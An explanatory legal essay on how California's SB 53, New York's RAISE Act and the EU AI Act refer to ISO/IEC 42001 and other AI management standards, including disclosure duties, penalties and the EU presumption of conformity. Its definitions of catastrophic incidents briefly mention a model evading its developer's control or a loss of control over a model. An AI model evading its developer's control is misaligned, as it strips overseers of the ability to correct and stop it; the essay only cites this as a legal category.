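# How frontier AI laws and codes refer to international AI management standards

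## Management standards and the ways a law can refer to them

A management system standard sets requirements for how an organisation runs its policies, roles, risk processes, audits and reviews, rather than for how a product must perform. ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, was the first such standard for artificial intelligence, and an outside body can certify an organisation against it. Laws such as the European Union's AI Act and California's SB 53, which cover companies that build the most capable AI models, mention "international standards", and ISO/IEC 42001 is the obvious candidate for such a standard.

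The legal effect of mentioning a standard in a law varies widely. In the strongest cases, the regulator may have to prove a breach if a company follows the standard, while in the weakest, whether a company follows it has no legal consequence. Telling these cases apart requires knowing roughly what the standard contains and how a legislature can bring a privately written document into a law.

### Who writes the standards

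ISO (the International Organization for Standardization) and IEC (the International Electrotechnical Commission) have national standards bodies as their members. Those bodies send experts to technical committees, which write the standards, and no legislature votes on them. SC 42, a subcommittee of a joint ISO and IEC committee, handles the standards for AI.

ISO standards are voluntary, and ISO keeps them quite separate from the law. Its guidance to drafting committees (ISO, 2019) bars standards from requiring, or even recommending, compliance with the law. Compliance is compulsory anyway, and including a reminder in only some standards could suggest that there are two classes of standard. For example, the 2016 version of the Rice Model, a sample text for drafters, required pesticide residues to be within the legal limit in the country of destination. In 2017 ISO replaced this with a requirement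 to have a procedure for identifying the limit.

An auditor can check that such a procedure exists, but according to the same guidance, it is unrealistic to expect them to verify that the organisation is aware of every law that applies to it. A certificate to an ISO standard is therefore good evidence of procedures but rather indirect evidence of legal compliance.

The texts are also for sale. ISO (2023) charges 225 Swiss francs for the 51 pages of ISO/IEC 42001, and its copyright notice forbids copying without written permission. Anyone who wants to check what a law's reference to the standard means has to buy it first.

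Regional bodies often adopt ISO texts whole. On 13 March 2026 CEN, one of the European standards bodies, approved ISO/IEC 42001 (*Information technology*, 2023) unchanged as a European standard. Standards bodies in 34 countries then had until September 2026 to make it a national standard. A European standard brings a legal benefit under the AI Act only if it is a harmonised standard, meaning one that European bodies draft at the European Commission's request, and the Commission has cited it in the EU's Official Journal. For quality management the Commission asked for a different document, which became EN 18286, because in its view the goals and definitions of ISO/IEC 42001 do not match what the Act requires.

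### What ISO/IEC 42001 requires

CEN-CENELEC's *prEN ISO/IEC 42001*, the draft European edition, reprints the international text. The requirements are in clauses 4 to 10 and follow a cycle of planning, doing, checking and correcting.

Under clause 4, an organisation works out its context. It determines which external and internal issues matter, such as applicable law or the competitive landscape; whether it builds, provides or uses AI systems; who its interested parties are; and which of their requirements it will address. It then sets the scope of the management system. The organisation chooses this scope itself, and the definitions let "organisation" mean one part of a larger company and "top management" mean whoever runs that part. A developer could therefore include its customer-facing chat service and exclude the training of new models.

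Clause 5 requires top management to adopt an AI policy that includes commitments to meet applicable requirements and to keep improving the management system. Top management must also assign responsibility for conformity and for reporting. The policy must be written down and shared within the organisation, but it must be made available to outsiders only "as appropriate", so there is no general duty to publish it.

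The core of the standard is clause 6, on planning. An organisation has to:

1. Set risk criteria that separate acceptable from unacceptable risks.
2. Assess its AI risks by a process that gives consistent and comparable results, looking at the consequences for itself, for individuals and for societies, and at likelihood where that applies.
3. Compare the results with its criteria and decide which risks to treat first.
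4. Choose controls, meaning measures that maintain or modify a risk, and check them against the reference list in Annex A to make sure that it has left out nothing necessary.
5. Write a statement of applicability, which lists the necessary controls and justifies each inclusion and exclusion.
6. Get the designated management to approve the treatment plan and to accept whatever risk remains.

A separate process covers impact assessment, which is about effects on individuals, groups and societies.

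Annex A lists 38 controls under nine objectives, according to a blog post by Mohandas for the association Women in CyberSecurity. The controls cover areas such as data, the life cycle of an AI system, and relations with suppliers and customers. The list is a reference, and an organisation may omit controls if it gives reasons, or design its own. The definition of a control includes a note that controls "may not always exert the intended or assumed modifying effect".

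Clause 6 doesn't define a level of risk that is too high; the organisation sets its own criteria. Two developers could find the same danger in similar models, and one could withhold its model while the other released it. Both could conform to the standard, provided that each had followed its process and the right manager had signed off. This is the standard's main limitation for a law about catastrophic harm. It is also deliberate, since the introduction leaves an organisation free to combine other frameworks, other standards and its own experience when it builds processes such as risk management.

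The remaining clauses cover the operation of the system. Clause 7 deals with resources, competence and records. Clause 8 requires the organisation to carry out the assessments and treatments it planned. Clause 9 requires it to monitor results, run a programme of internal audits, and hold management reviews, in which top management looks at the findings and decides on changes. The organisation can hire outsiders to do the internal audits. When something fails to meet a requirement, clause 10 requires corrective action, which means removing the cause so that the failure does not recur.

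Independent certification bodies, not ISO, issue certificates to ISO standards. ISO distinguishes certification from accreditation, in which another body confirms that a certification body operates according to international standards. Accreditation is optional too, so two certificates to the same standard can rest on different amounts of checking. Even accredited certification has a modest purpose. *The Expected outcomes of Management Systems Certification* (2018), from the Italian accreditation body Accredia, lists what customers should be able to expect of an organisation with an accredited certificate, including a management system that suits its context and the certificate's scope, attention to risks, and an effective internal audit and management review. On products, the list includes only that the organisation has specified their characteristics and monitors them.

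The standard is still useful. A developer that has implemented it can show a regulator who was responsible for a decision, what risks the company had identified by then, and why it chose one control over another, which many companies could not do on request.

### Guidance, security certificates and the NIST framework

Several other documents appear alongside ISO/IEC 42001 in laws and company policies, and people confuse them. ISO's *What's the difference between A 'Type A' and 'Type B' MSS?* provides the most useful distinction between management system standards (MSS). A Type A standard, such as ISO/IEC 42001, contains requirements, so an organisation can claim to conform to it and an auditor can certify the claim. A Type B standard contains only recommendations, so nobody can certify against it.

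ISO 31000, the general standard on risk management, is a 16-page set of guidelines with no requirements. Organisations can use it as a benchmark but not for certification (ISO, 2018). ISO/IEC 23894 applies those guidelines to AI. It copies the clause structure of ISO 31000 and adds AI-specific advice in places, but for several of the general principles the entry reads "No specific guidance beyond ISO 31000:2018" (CEN-CENELEC, *EN ISO/IEC 23894:2024*, 2024). Any organisation may adapt the advice to its own circumstances. A company's claim that it "follows ISO/IEC 23894" is therefore hard to prove and nearly as hard to refute.

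The same document warns that "risk" has different meanings in different standards. In ISO 31000 and related standards, it means a deviation from objectives, whether good or bad. In some other international standards, especially on safety, it means only possible harm. ISO/IEC 42001 starts from the two-sided meaning but lets an organisation adopt a safety definition instead. Laws on frontier AI are concerned with harm to the public, but a company can meet the standard with a risk process built around its own objectives rather than that harm.

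ISO/IEC 27001 is a Type A standard like ISO/IEC 42001, but it covers information security, which means keeping information confidential, intact and available. For an AI developer, that includes protecting model weights, the learned numbers in a trained model, from theft. It does not cover what the model does when someone uses it. The two standards share clause numbers and much of their wording because ISO gives its newer management standards a common structure, so a company that already follows one has much of what the other requires. ISO sells the two together as the *AI and information security management package* for 342 francs. When a developer advertises "ISO certification", it is therefore worth asking which standard it means and which part of the company is certified.

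The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government agency, publishes the AI Risk Management Framework for free. NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023) divides the work into four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. The govern function applies to all of an organisation's risk management, while NIST intends the other three for particular systems and stages of development. The actions under these functions are not a checklist, and there is no certificate for following them. A note in ISO/IEC 42001 mentions the framework as a description of who does what over the life of an AI system. The framework can count as an international standard only on a generous reading, but a law that refers to "national standards" or "recognised frameworks" might well cover it.

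### From compulsion to silence

A legislature that wants to use a standard has roughly seven options. They differ mainly in who has to prove what. In order of legal force, from the strongest down:

1. The law makes the standard mandatory. An authority then has to prove only that a company departed from it, and the company gains nothing by proving that its own method was just as safe. The US Congress did this for toys in 2008, when it turned ASTM F963, the work of a private standards body, into a federal safety rule.

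2. The law gives those who follow the standard a presumption of conformity. The legal duty stays in general terms and the standard is one way to meet it. A company that takes this way has to prove that it followed the standard; after that, as the European Commission puts it, the burden is on public authorities to disprove conformity. A company that goes its own way may be complying just as well, but has to prove it from scratch. EU toy law works like this with the EN 71 standards. The presumption reaches only as far as the standard does, and under the AI Act an annex to each cited standard will map its clauses to the legal requirements.

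3. The law provides a statutory defence. Here the burden stays on the company, which must prove that it followed a recognised framework. If it succeeds, it defeats the claim even though the harm occurred. Under an Ohio statute of 2018, a business that suffers a data breach has a defence to certain negligence claims if its written security programme reasonably conforms to a listed framework, and the ISO/IEC 27000 family is on the list.

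4. The law imposes a duty to consider standards, or to disclose what the company does about them. An authority has to prove that the company gave no such account, or gave a false one. Ignoring the standard is lawful as long as the company is open about it. US listed companies have lived with a rule of this type since the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002: they must disclose whether they have a code of ethics for senior financial officers and, if they have none, explain why.

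5. The law permits a company to rely on a standard. The company may offer its conformity as part of its case, but it still has to prove that it met the legal duty, and the authority may give the standard little weight. The EU's data protection regulation treats approved certification this way, as "an element" in demonstrating that security is adequate.

6. The law encourages the use of a standard. Nobody has to prove anything. A 2013 US executive order on cybersecurity, for instance, set up a voluntary programme to support owners of critical infrastructure in adopting a NIST framework.

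7. The law is silent. A general duty such as reasonable care applies, and either side may use a standard as evidence of what careful organisations do. A restaurant facing a food poisoning claim could produce its certificate to ISO 22000, the food safety management standard. The court would decide what that was worth.

The order in the middle of this ranking is arguable. A disclosure duty ranks above permission because a company can violate it. Yet permission may be more useful to a company with a good management system, since the standard then counts towards the substance of its case, while a company with no system could satisfy a bare disclosure rule by saying so. The order at the bottom is arguable too, because a statute that doesn't mention a standard but imposes a strict duty of care and large damages can push companies towards one more strongly than official encouragement does, since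 they will want evidence to show a judge.

### Naming a standard and giving it effect

A law or code on frontier AI can refer to standards with or without naming them. *References to standards in regulations*, a page by the Croatian standards body HZN, sorts references into dated, undated and general ones. A dated reference fixes an edition, such as ISO/IEC 42001:2023, and later revisions have no effect until the legislature amends the law. An undated reference takes in each new edition automatically, which gives a standards committee some influence over the law. The difference matters for the documents here because ISO has marked ISO 31000 for revision and NIST is revising its framework. A general reference covers a whole class of standards without listing any.

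The phrase "international standards", with no further detail, is a very loose general reference. It covers ISO/IEC 42001, ISO/IEC 27001 and even the 16-page ISO 31000, which contains no requirements. It is hard to see how a regulator could establish that a developer had failed to take account of "international standards" when the developer can choose any of them.

HZN's page also distinguishes exclusive references, which make the standard the only way to meet a rule, from indicative ones, which make it one way among others. This raises the question of whether the standard changes anyone's legal position. A simple test is to imagine two developers that are identical except that one follows ISO/IEC 42001. If the law treats them differently, the difference can lie in what they must do, who carries the burden of proof, or what happens after something goes wrong. If the law treats them the same,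 the reference matters for politics or procurement, and a lawyer can largely ignore it.

Whether a statute mentions ISO is a poor guide to its legal force. The Ohio statute names its frameworks and changes the outcome of lawsuits. The 2013 executive order also pointed to a particular framework, but it did not change the legal position of private companies. Sarbanes-Oxley does not prescribe an existing code of ethics, yet a company can break the law by failing to report whether it has adopted a code.

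A voluntary standard can also acquire legal consequences through a company's own statements, even though the standard's drafters gave it none. If a developer publishes a statement that it follows a standard it has no obligation to follow, and the law punishes false statements, the developer can be penalized if the claim is untrue.

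## Disclosure duties in California and New York

California and New York both require the largest frontier developers to publish how they deal with international standards, but neither state requires them to follow one. Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's SB 53 on 29 September 2025, and it has been in force since the start of 2026. New York's RAISE Act borrows most of its wording from SB 53 and takes effect on 1 January 2027.

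SB 53 requires a large frontier developer to have a frontier AI framework, a document describing how it manages catastrophic risk. A large frontier developer is a company that has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations and that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also be of a kind listed in the law, such as expert-level help with a biological weapon or a model evading its developer's control.

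### The standards clause, word by word

Section 22757.12(a)(1) of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires a large frontier developer to "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" its framework. The framework must describe how the developer "approaches" ten matters. The first is how it builds "national standards, international standards, and industry-consensus best practices" into the framework itself.

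The company has to describe its own approach, whether or not it has adopted ISO/IEC 42001. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for the bill's last committee hearing, supports this reading. According to the analysis, the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards" for the disclosures, and developers have to explain "whether and how" they assess, mitigate and manage catastrophic risk. If the bill leaves open even whether a developer assesses risk, it is hard to see how it could make a management standard compulsory.

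The act could also be read more strictly, as requiring developers to incorporate some standards, since arguably they cannot otherwise describe how they approach incorporating them. An earlier draft used the phrase "how, if at all" for one item in the framework and "the extent to which, and how" for another, and the final list contains neither phrase. Courts must also construe the act liberally. However, the fifth item, on using third parties to assess risk, is worded the same way, so the stricter reading would make outside assessment compulsory. Legislators are very unlikely to have intended that, because they had just removed a requirement for independent audits. A liberal construction would also have to serve the act's purpose, which is transparency, and a developer serves that purpose quite well by openly declining to adopt a standard.

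The framework must still cover all ten matters, so a developer that left out standards altogether would not comply. It is less clear how much the developer must say about them, because the act sets no minimum level of detail. A single sentence on standards, such as "We take account of relevant national and international standards and industry best practices when we review this document," would probably be enough, though readers would learn almost nothing from it.

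The developer also chooses the standards. The act defines twelve terms, including "deploy" and "property", but not "standard". ISO/IEC 42001 and ISO/IEC 27001 are clearly international standards, and a developer could offer NIST's AI Risk Management Framework as a national one. The third category is even easier to fill, because the Legislature's findings in the act describe creating, using and publishing frontier AI frameworks as an industry best practice. A developer could therefore truthfully cite its competitors' frameworks. The same finding calls for "mandatory, standardized, and objective reporting", but a clause that gives developers this much choice is unlikely to produce it.

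The last words, "into its frontier AI framework", further limit the clause to the document about catastrophic risk, excluding the rest of the company's management. A certificate for a consumer chat service is relevant only if the framework relies on it. A developer can also build parts of ISO/IEC 42001 into its framework, such as the internal audits of clause 9, without seeking a certificate.

ISO/IEC 42001 may be more useful for some of the other nine items. One is about internal governance practices that ensure the company carries out its processes, and a developer can address it with the roles, audits and corrective actions already set out in the standard. Another covers the security of unreleased model weights, where ISO/IEC 27001 fits better. The developer also has to describe the thresholds at which a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk, but neither standard supplies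 them.

One reference to good practice in SB 53 is weaker still. A developer that deploys a new frontier model must publish a transparency report about it and is "encouraged, but not required" to match or exceed industry best practices in that report.

### How the wording came about

SB 53's predecessor, SB 1047, would have required outside audits and created a state board to set auditing standards for frontier developers. Newsom vetoed it in 2024. Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both bills, then introduced the narrower SB 53.

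The standards clause was added late. The committee's earlier *SB 53* analysis, from July 2025, lists nine items that developers would have had to describe "in specific detail", and none concerns standards. National and international standards appeared only as something for the Attorney General to reflect when updating the definition of a covered developer. At that stage the committee also proposed yearly third-party audits, starting in 2030.

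By 5 September, legislators had removed the audits, the Attorney General's power to make rules and the phrase "in specific detail" from the bill, and had lowered the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. They had also added the clause on standards. According to the transcript in CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2025), Wiener told the September hearing that the safety disclosures "have been streamlined and simplified". Adam Billen of Encode, an advocacy group that sponsored the bill, said the last amendments came out of negotiations with the governor's administration and other parties.

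Nobody at the hearing mentioned the clause on international standards, and the committee's list of recent changes omits it. The timing would fit a trade of outside checks for a mention of standards, but the record doesn't show that one took place. The Assembly passed the bill the day after the hearing and the Senate the day after that, as LegiScan's *CA SB53* records. This history would give a court little help in deciding what legislators meant by "international standards".

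### How a voluntary standard gains legal weight

If two large frontier developers are identical except that one follows ISO/IEC 42001, both have the same duty under the standards clause, and the Attorney General would have to prove the same things against either. Any difference in their legal positions comes from what each company has written about itself.

The main route is a developer's duty to comply with its own framework. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chaired the Assembly committee, said in Bloomberg Law's *California Lawmakers Beef Up AI Safety Bill Over Tech Opposition* (2025) that developers define their own safety protocols and make them public, "and then they will have to follow them". Under the final act, failing to comply with the framework is punishable even if it harms nobody.

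If a company's framework says "We audit our catastrophic risk process every year, as ISO/IEC 42001 requires," and the company skips a year, it has violated California law. No other developer has to run that audit, and ISO can't compel anyone to, but this company made the standard binding on itself by publishing the sentence. If the framework had instead said "Our process is informed by ISO/IEC 42001," the company would have promised nothing it could fail to do. A precise promise therefore carries more legal risk than a vague one, and a cautious lawyer will prefer the vague one. This is probably the main weakness of the design, since outsiders can check only the precise promises.

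The second route is the ban on materially false or misleading statements. No frontier developer, large or small, may make such a statement about catastrophic risk from its models or about how it manages that risk. A large frontier developer also may not make one about how it implements or complies with its framework. Both rules also cover statements made outside the framework, so a statement on a sales page or in a press release can violate the act.

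The ban has limits that matter for claims about standards. A false claim to an ISO/IEC 27001 certificate for a billing system may be deceptive, but it is hardly a statement about catastrophic risk, so other laws would have to deal with it. The penalty section applies only to large frontier developers, so the prohibition carries no civil penalty for smaller ones. The ban also exempts statements that were both made in good faith and reasonable under the circumstances. If an executive sincerely believes that the company conforms to ISO/IEC 42001 but has never asked anyone to check, a statement to that effect would be in good faith but hard to defend as reasonable.

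Under a third rule, a large frontier developer that makes a material modification to its framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days, which makes it awkward to drop a standard quietly. The act doesn't define "material". Updating a reference to a newer edition of a standard would probably not count, while abandoning certification might, if the framework had relied on it. No official has to approve the change, so a developer that finds its commitment to ISO/IEC 42001 burdensome can remove it and explain why. It is risky to stop following the commitment before amending the framework.

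Civil penalties go up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity, and only the Attorney General can sue for them. Business groups told the Assembly committee that this was excessive for what might be a paperwork error. They asked for 60 days to correct mistakes and for enforcement focused on material failures. The final act gives no such period. Even so, $1 million is about 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company the clause covers. The total penalty would depend on how a court counts violations, and the act has no rule for that.

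To enforce SB 53, the Attorney General also has to learn of violations. Most people who know whether a developer runs its internal audits work for the developer, and the law protects employees who report violations if their job involves assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. The September amendments removed contractors from this protection. According to the committee's analysis, outside auditors are therefore not covered. That would include an auditor from a certification body who noticed that the developer's practices didn't match its published framework.

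### What California officials can add

Two other parts of SB 53 mention standards or something similar, and readers could easily mistake these parts for provisions that give ISO standards a role in the law.

First, the state's Department of Technology must recommend to the Legislature, by 1 January 2027 and every year after that, whether to update the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer". The definitions are meant to reflect technological developments, scientific literature and "widely accepted national and international standards". The Department must also take into account similar thresholds in international standards or federal law, and align with a federal definition where that is consistent with the act's purposes.

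The Department's recommendations concern who falls under the act. It has no mandate here to recommend which standards a developer should follow, and the Legislature can ignore its advice. ISO/IEC 42001 would be of little help in deciding who is covered, because it applies to organisations of every size and doesn't sort models by computing power. A future international standard that set a computing-power threshold could influence the recommendations.

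The second is a provision on federal documents, and it is much stronger. Frontier developers have to report critical safety incidents, such as a loss of control over a model that causes death or injury, to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovery. The Office may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document as an alternative. It works as follows:

1. The Office checks that the federal document contains incident reporting requirements at least substantially equivalent to California's, and that its purpose is to assess, detect or mitigate catastrophic risk.
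2. It designates the document by regulation.
3. A developer declares to the Office that it intends to comply in this way.
4. To the extent that the developer then meets the federal requirements, the act deems it to comply with California's section on incident reporting.
5. If the developer fails to meet them, that failure is itself a violation of SB 53.

The fourth step gives a company more than a presumption of conformity, because "deemed" means the authority cannot show otherwise. The fifth step can turn non-binding federal guidance into a legal duty for any developer that has chosen it.

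ISO standards can't qualify because they are not federal documents, and ISO/IEC 42001 contains no duty to report an incident to a government within a fixed time. NIST's framework is a federal document, but it would not count as equivalent because it has no comparable reporting rule. An ISO text could qualify only indirectly, if a federal agency adopted it in a document that also contained suitable reporting requirements. Even then, the benefit would cover only incident reports, and the developer would still have to publish its own framework and describe its approach to standards.

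No California agency can issue binding rules under the act on what "international standards" means or what an adequate disclosure contains. The September amendments removed the Attorney General's power to make rules, and the Office of Emergency Services can make them only to designate federal documents. The yearly reports that begin in January 2027 may not clarify these points either. The Office's report covers critical safety incidents, the Attorney General's covers reports from whistleblowers, and the Department of Technology's covers the definitions. An authoritative reading of the standards clause would most likely have to come from a court, in a case the Attorney General chose to bring.

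### Three imagined disclosures

Imagine three large frontier developers, Alder, Birch and Cedar, each of which publishes a framework that is complete apart from the item on standards.

Alder writes: "We hold a certificate to ISO/IEC 42001:2023 for the operation of our consumer chat service. The certificate does not cover model training." This statement is lawful if it is true. The certificate has little to do with catastrophic risk, but Alder has described what it covers and what it doesn't. To be safe, Alder should also mention national standards and best practices, since the clause lists those as well.

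Alder could get into trouble by leaving out the second sentence. Next to a passage about safeguards during training, the first sentence alone could mislead a reader into thinking that an auditor had examined those safeguards. Alder could also get into trouble if the certificate later lapses. If it promised to keep the certificate, letting it lapse breaks its own framework. If it only reported the certificate as a fact, it is less clear whether leaving the outdated statement on its website counts as making a false one, but Alder would do well to correct it promptly.

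Birch writes: "We considered ISO/IEC 42001 and decided not to adopt it, because it leaves each organisation to set its own risk criteria. We set our own capability thresholds, use NIST guidance for security, and compare our framework every year with those of other developers." This is lawful too, and the Attorney General can't penalise Birch for making the wrong choice. But the statement has to be accurate, and "we considered" is false if nobody at Birch ever looked at the standard. Birch also has to carry out the yearly comparison, since it has now committed to it.

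Cedar writes, "Our management of catastrophic risk is aligned with ISO/IEC 42001." But Cedar has no AI policy, no internal audits and no statement of applicability. Someone added the line because a competitor had one. The statement is very likely unlawful because it is a false claim about how Cedar manages catastrophic risk, and it was not reasonable, since nobody checked it.

Cedar's lawyers could make two arguments. The first is that "aligned" has no fixed meaning. This is true, and it would be a serious problem for the Attorney General if Cedar had put half of the standard into practice, but it is a poor argument for a company that has done none of it. The second is that the claim wasn't material, because conforming to ISO/IEC 42001 would have shown little about catastrophic risk. This argument is better than it first appears, because the standard sets no level of acceptable risk. Still,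 a reader would take Cedar's sentence to mean that it had a working system of audits and reviews, and whether such a system exists seems material enough.

If Cedar had hired a competent consultant who wrongly told it that it conformed, the good faith exception would probably protect it, at least until it learned of the mistake. SB 53 gives Alder no presumption of conformity, reduced penalty or statutory defence for following a standard, though lawmakers in Colorado and Texas have written such defences into AI laws. But a certificate might help Alder under the same good faith exception. If the Attorney General challenged Alder's claim that it follows ISO/IEC 42001, an outside auditor's findings would be good evidence that Alder had reasonable grounds for the claim. Birch follows no management standard, so it has no such claim to defend.

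### New York's RAISE Act

Newsom described SB 53 as a blueprint for other states, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, and New York's lawmakers soon modelled their own law on it. They had passed a rather different version of that law, the RAISE Act, in June 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on 19 December 2025 on condition that the legislature amend it, and she signed the amendment on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amendment replaced the original text with one close to California's.

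The amended text in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) repeats the standards clause almost word for word, with the three categories in the same order, and again names no standard. The introductory wording differs in that a California framework describes how the developer "approaches" the ten matters, while a New York framework "describes in detail how the large frontier developer handles" them.

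In New York's wording, "handles" adds little, but "in detail" could matter more, because the state could cite it against a developer that offers one generic sentence. Birch's answer would probably pass in New York, since Birch gives reasons and explains what it does instead. A bare "we take account of relevant standards" might not. A developer that publishes one framework for both states therefore has reason to follow New York's wording. New York's requirement is similar to one for "specific detail" that California's legislators removed from their bill in the summer of 2025.

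The table sets out the other differences that bear on standards and on enforcement.

| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act as amended) |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days from discovery | 72 hours from determining, or having facts to reasonably believe, that one occurred |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for each later one |
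| Registration | None | Disclosure statement, renewed at least every two years, and a share of the regulator's costs |
| Power to make rules | Designating federal documents on incident reporting | Implementing the whole act, including extra reporting or publication duties |
| Encouragement to follow industry best practices | Yes, for transparency reports | No |
| State advice on definitions that reflects international standards | Yes, every year | No |

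Both states ban materially false or misleading statements in the same terms, with the same good-faith exception, and both have the 30-day rule. Cedar's claim would therefore be equally unlawful in both states, but repeating it would cost Cedar more in New York. The original RAISE Act would have set much higher penalties, up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for repeat offences. It also contained whistleblower protections, which the amended act lacks.

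New York's option to comply through federal documents is also narrow, covering only the reporting of critical safety incidents. ISO standards do not qualify, for the same reasons as in California. New York adds a requirement that developers who use this option send the state copies of their federal incident reports when they file them, as Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) also notes.

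For standards, the most important difference is likely to be the regulator. New York's act creates an office within the Department of Financial Services and authorises it to adopt rules as needed, while no California agency has a comparable power. Where this would help safety and transparency, the office may consider further reporting or publication requirements, including requiring developers to send it their frameworks. It could plausibly require developers to list each standard they use by number and edition, or to state the scope of every certificate.

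It is doubtful that the office could also require developers to adopt a standard, because the duty it would be implementing is a duty to describe. The amendment's sponsor, Senator Andrew Gounardes, seems to see this as a gap. He also introduced a second New York State Senate bill with the same title, from May 2026, which would direct the office to set minimum standards for frameworks and to consider national and international standards when doing so.

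## The EU presumption of conformity and its gap for general-purpose models

The EU's AI Act gives developers who follow a harmonised standard a legal advantage, called the presumption of conformity. California and New York give developers no legal advantage just for following a standard. The Act extends the presumption to general-purpose AI models, the broadly capable models behind chatbots and coding agents, but no provider of such a model can use it yet. The European Commission must first request a harmonised standard, and it seems to have requested AI standards only for high-risk AI systems, such as software that ranks job applicants.

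### From request to citation

The European Commission, in a reply to the European Ombudsman, traces the method to 1985, when EU product laws began to set only "essential requirements" and leave the technical detail to harmonised standards. Pouget, Holtman and Emborg (2022), in *Standard Setting*, divide the route to legal effect under the AI Act into six steps:

1. Request. The Commission names the legal requirements that it wants standards for and sets a deadline. Representatives of EU governments have to approve the request. The standards bodies may refuse it, but they usually accept, even when they doubt that they can meet the deadline.
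2. Drafting. For AI, the work falls to JTC 21, the joint committee of the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC. National standards bodies send experts, whom CEN and CENELEC do not pay, and the experts work by consensus and in confidence.
3. Public enquiry. The national bodies collect comments on a complete draft and vote on it. The comments often conflict, and the drafters sometimes drop a controversial passage altogether. The standard may then cover less than the Commission ordered.
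4. Formal vote. The national bodies accept or reject the revised text. A rejection can send it back for more drafting.
5. Publication. CEN and CENELEC publish the standard, usually for sale. It is now a European standard, but it gives nobody a presumption.
6. Assessment and citation. The Commission checks the text against its request and against the Act. If it is satisfied, it cites the standard in the EU's Official Journal, and the presumption begins.

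The Commission can refuse at the sixth step. It often hires consultants for this check, but for the AI Act it is relying on its research centre and its AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models. In February 2025 about a dozen officials held a trial review of all the drafts. They found problems with the drafts' level of detail, structure and scope, and with how the standards fitted together.

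One criterion on the reviewers' checklist is that a standard should set requirements for a product's design and properties, not for a company's competence or resources. Management standards fit this criterion poorly. The Commission can't apply it literally to every AI standard, since it has itself requested one on quality management. Still, the checklist suggests that the EU designed this procedure with products in mind, whereas ISO/IEC 42001 covers how an organization manages AI.

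Any member state or the European Parliament may formally object that a cited standard does not satisfy the law. The Commission then decides whether to keep, restrict or withdraw the citation.

### What the presumption is worth

The presumption moves the burden of proof to the authorities, but they can rebut it. For example, if a provider relies on a cited standard for human oversight and an authority still suspects that the oversight is inadequate, the authority can rebut the presumption by proving that the provider departed from the standard or that the system breaches the Act despite meeting it.

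Harmonised standards are voluntary. Pouget and colleagues point out that a provider may work from the legal text instead, perhaps with the help of books or lawyers. But Teresa Anjinho, the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, wrote to the Commission in September 2025 that following harmonised standards can in practice be the only way for a company to demonstrate compliance (*How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*). Both descriptions may be right, depending on how hard it is to prove compliance with a given duty without a standard. A provider can easily show that a training-data summary exists, but showing that its risk management is adequate is much harder without an agreed yardstick, so a presumption of conformity would be most useful there.

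Under Article 40 of the EU AI Act, the presumption of conformity applies only "to the extent that those standards cover those requirements or obligations". A provider may follow part of a standard and claim the presumption for that part.

Standards bodies have an incentive to claim wide coverage, and the European Commission has set rules against this. Its *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.6.2025 on a standardisation request* (2025), C(2025) 3871, requires Annex Z, which maps a standard's clauses to the Act, to also list the relevant requirements that the standard leaves out. Where the standard defines a term differently from the Act, the Act's definition prevails.

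Under another of these rules, a clause that only refers to a second standard may not claim to cover the legal requirements that the second standard addresses. So if a future European standard contained the sentence "The provider shall apply ISO/IEC 42001," that sentence alone would not bring ISO/IEC 42001 within the presumption. The drafters would have to write the substance of ISO/IEC 42001 into the harmonised standard itself, and the Commission would have to accept it.

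The same decision lets JTC 21 base harmonised standards wholly or partly on ISO and IEC texts, but only on the fairly demanding condition that they are compatible with the Act's definitions, objectives and approach. European drafters usually prefer to build on international work, partly because world trade rules discourage countries from using their own standards to keep out imports.

### General-purpose models in the text of the Act

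Article 40(1) covers "high-risk AI systems or general-purpose AI models", so a harmonised standard could give model providers a presumption of conformity with the duties in Sections 2 and 3 of the Act's Chapter V.

Section 2 applies to general-purpose models. *Article 53*, in the European Commission's online edition of the Act, lists the main duties. A provider must keep technical documentation, give information to companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy, and publish a summary of the training content. Open-source models are exempt from the first two duties unless they carry systemic risk. Section 3 adds duties for general-purpose AI models with systemic risk, the Act's category for the most capable ones. Their providers must also evaluate their models, assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the models and their physical infrastructure.

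For the main duties, Article 53(4) and the matching paragraph of the EU AI Act's *Article 55*, paragraph 2, give providers three ways to show that they comply:

- They may rely on a code of practice "until a harmonised standard is published".
- They may comply with a harmonised standard and receive the presumption, as far as the standard covers the duty.
- They may demonstrate "alternative adequate means of compliance", which the Commission then assesses.

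Providers of general-purpose models cannot use a harmonised standard to show compliance because none exists for these models. They can rely on the Code of Practice, the EU's voluntary code of 2025, but this is the weaker option. The European Commission's *General FAQ* describes the presumption of conformity as unique to harmonised standards. The Code therefore helps a provider prove compliance but does not formally move the burden of proof to the Commission.

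Read literally, these paragraphs require a provider to demonstrate alternative means of compliance if it does not follow a code "or" does not comply with a standard. Every signatory of the Code would then have to demonstrate alternative means as well, since no standard exists for it to follow. That would make the Code nearly pointless, so the legislators almost certainly meant providers that do neither.

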